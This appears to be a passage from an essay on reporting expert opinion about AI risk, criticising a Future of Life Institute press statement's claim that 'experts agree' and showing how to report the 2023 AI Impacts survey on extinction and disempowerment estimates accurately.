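Careful syntheses also become outdated quickly. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour. In May, METR estimated the length of software tasks that Anthropic's Mythos could complete 80% of the time at over three hours.

### "Experts agree"

The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), a press statement of 18 November, opens by claiming that "Experts agree" the race to build self-improving AI will soon produce systems beyond human control and may kill millions of people. Later in the statement, the institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, says that "most experts believe" people will lose the ability to monitor, understand or control AI systems if they let the systems improve themselves,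 "threatening billions of lives". The institute cites no survey or synthesis for either claim.

The list of prominent people in the press statement doesn't supply the missing evidence of a scientific consensus. The Nobel laureates, Fields medallists and well-known authors on it signed a text urging people to curb Anthropic's political influence and reject its "reckless bid for technological dominance". Someone could sign that out of a general dislike of powerful companies, without any opinion about whether self-improving AI can be controlled.

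Existing surveys give weaker support than either phrase suggests. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 299 respondents about the argument that AI systems doing nearly all research would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly right, but it concerned the speed of progress, not loss of control. When AI Impacts asked about a catastrophe from losing control, the median was 10%. Those answers are three years old, and opinion may have changed a lot since. The untraced survey that made news in November 2026 doesn't show whether researchers now expect to lose control, because wanting to slow or stop development is different from expecting that outcome.

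The institute would have done better to write that more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, see a real risk that AI development will outrun people's ability to control it. That claim is true, any reader can check it, and it is more embarrassing for Anthropic than a claim about anonymous experts.

### A fair sentence about the 2023 survey

Here is a way to report the result that most of the earlier objections leave standing:

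In October 2023, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, and 15% of those it contacted responded. Of the 1,321 who estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, about half said 5% or less and 47% said 10% or more.

The date shows that the answers came before three years of rapid progress. Naming AI Impacts lets readers look up the questions and the funding. "15% of the authors it contacted from six leading AI venues" replaces "AI researchers" so that readers know who was eligible and can judge how much it matters that most of them didn't reply.

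Of the 2,778 respondents, 1,321 saw this wording. Quoting the full total would be wrong because the others saw a different variant or none. "Estimated the probability" presents the figure as the respondents' judgment, whereas "there is a 5% chance" would present it as fact. "Future AI advances" identifies the general version of the question, which did not assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist or mention losing control. The outcome appears in full because nobody knows how much of each estimate was for extinction alone.

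The two shares at the end give the summary of opinion that people usually look for in the median. They show a field split nearly in half, with hardly anyone between 5% and 10%. A campaigner quoting only the worried half, or a company quoting only the calm half, would have to leave out the other. A policy paper has more room and should add that the share giving at least 10% ranged from 38% to 51% across the survey's four questions.

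A speaker with ten seconds could say that in a 2023 survey, nearly half of the AI researchers who answered put the chance of AI wiping out or permanently disempowering humanity at one in ten or more, while about half put it at one in twenty or less. This summary includes the disagreement because listeners wouldn't know to ask about it. It leaves out the sponsor and the response rate, which they can ask about.
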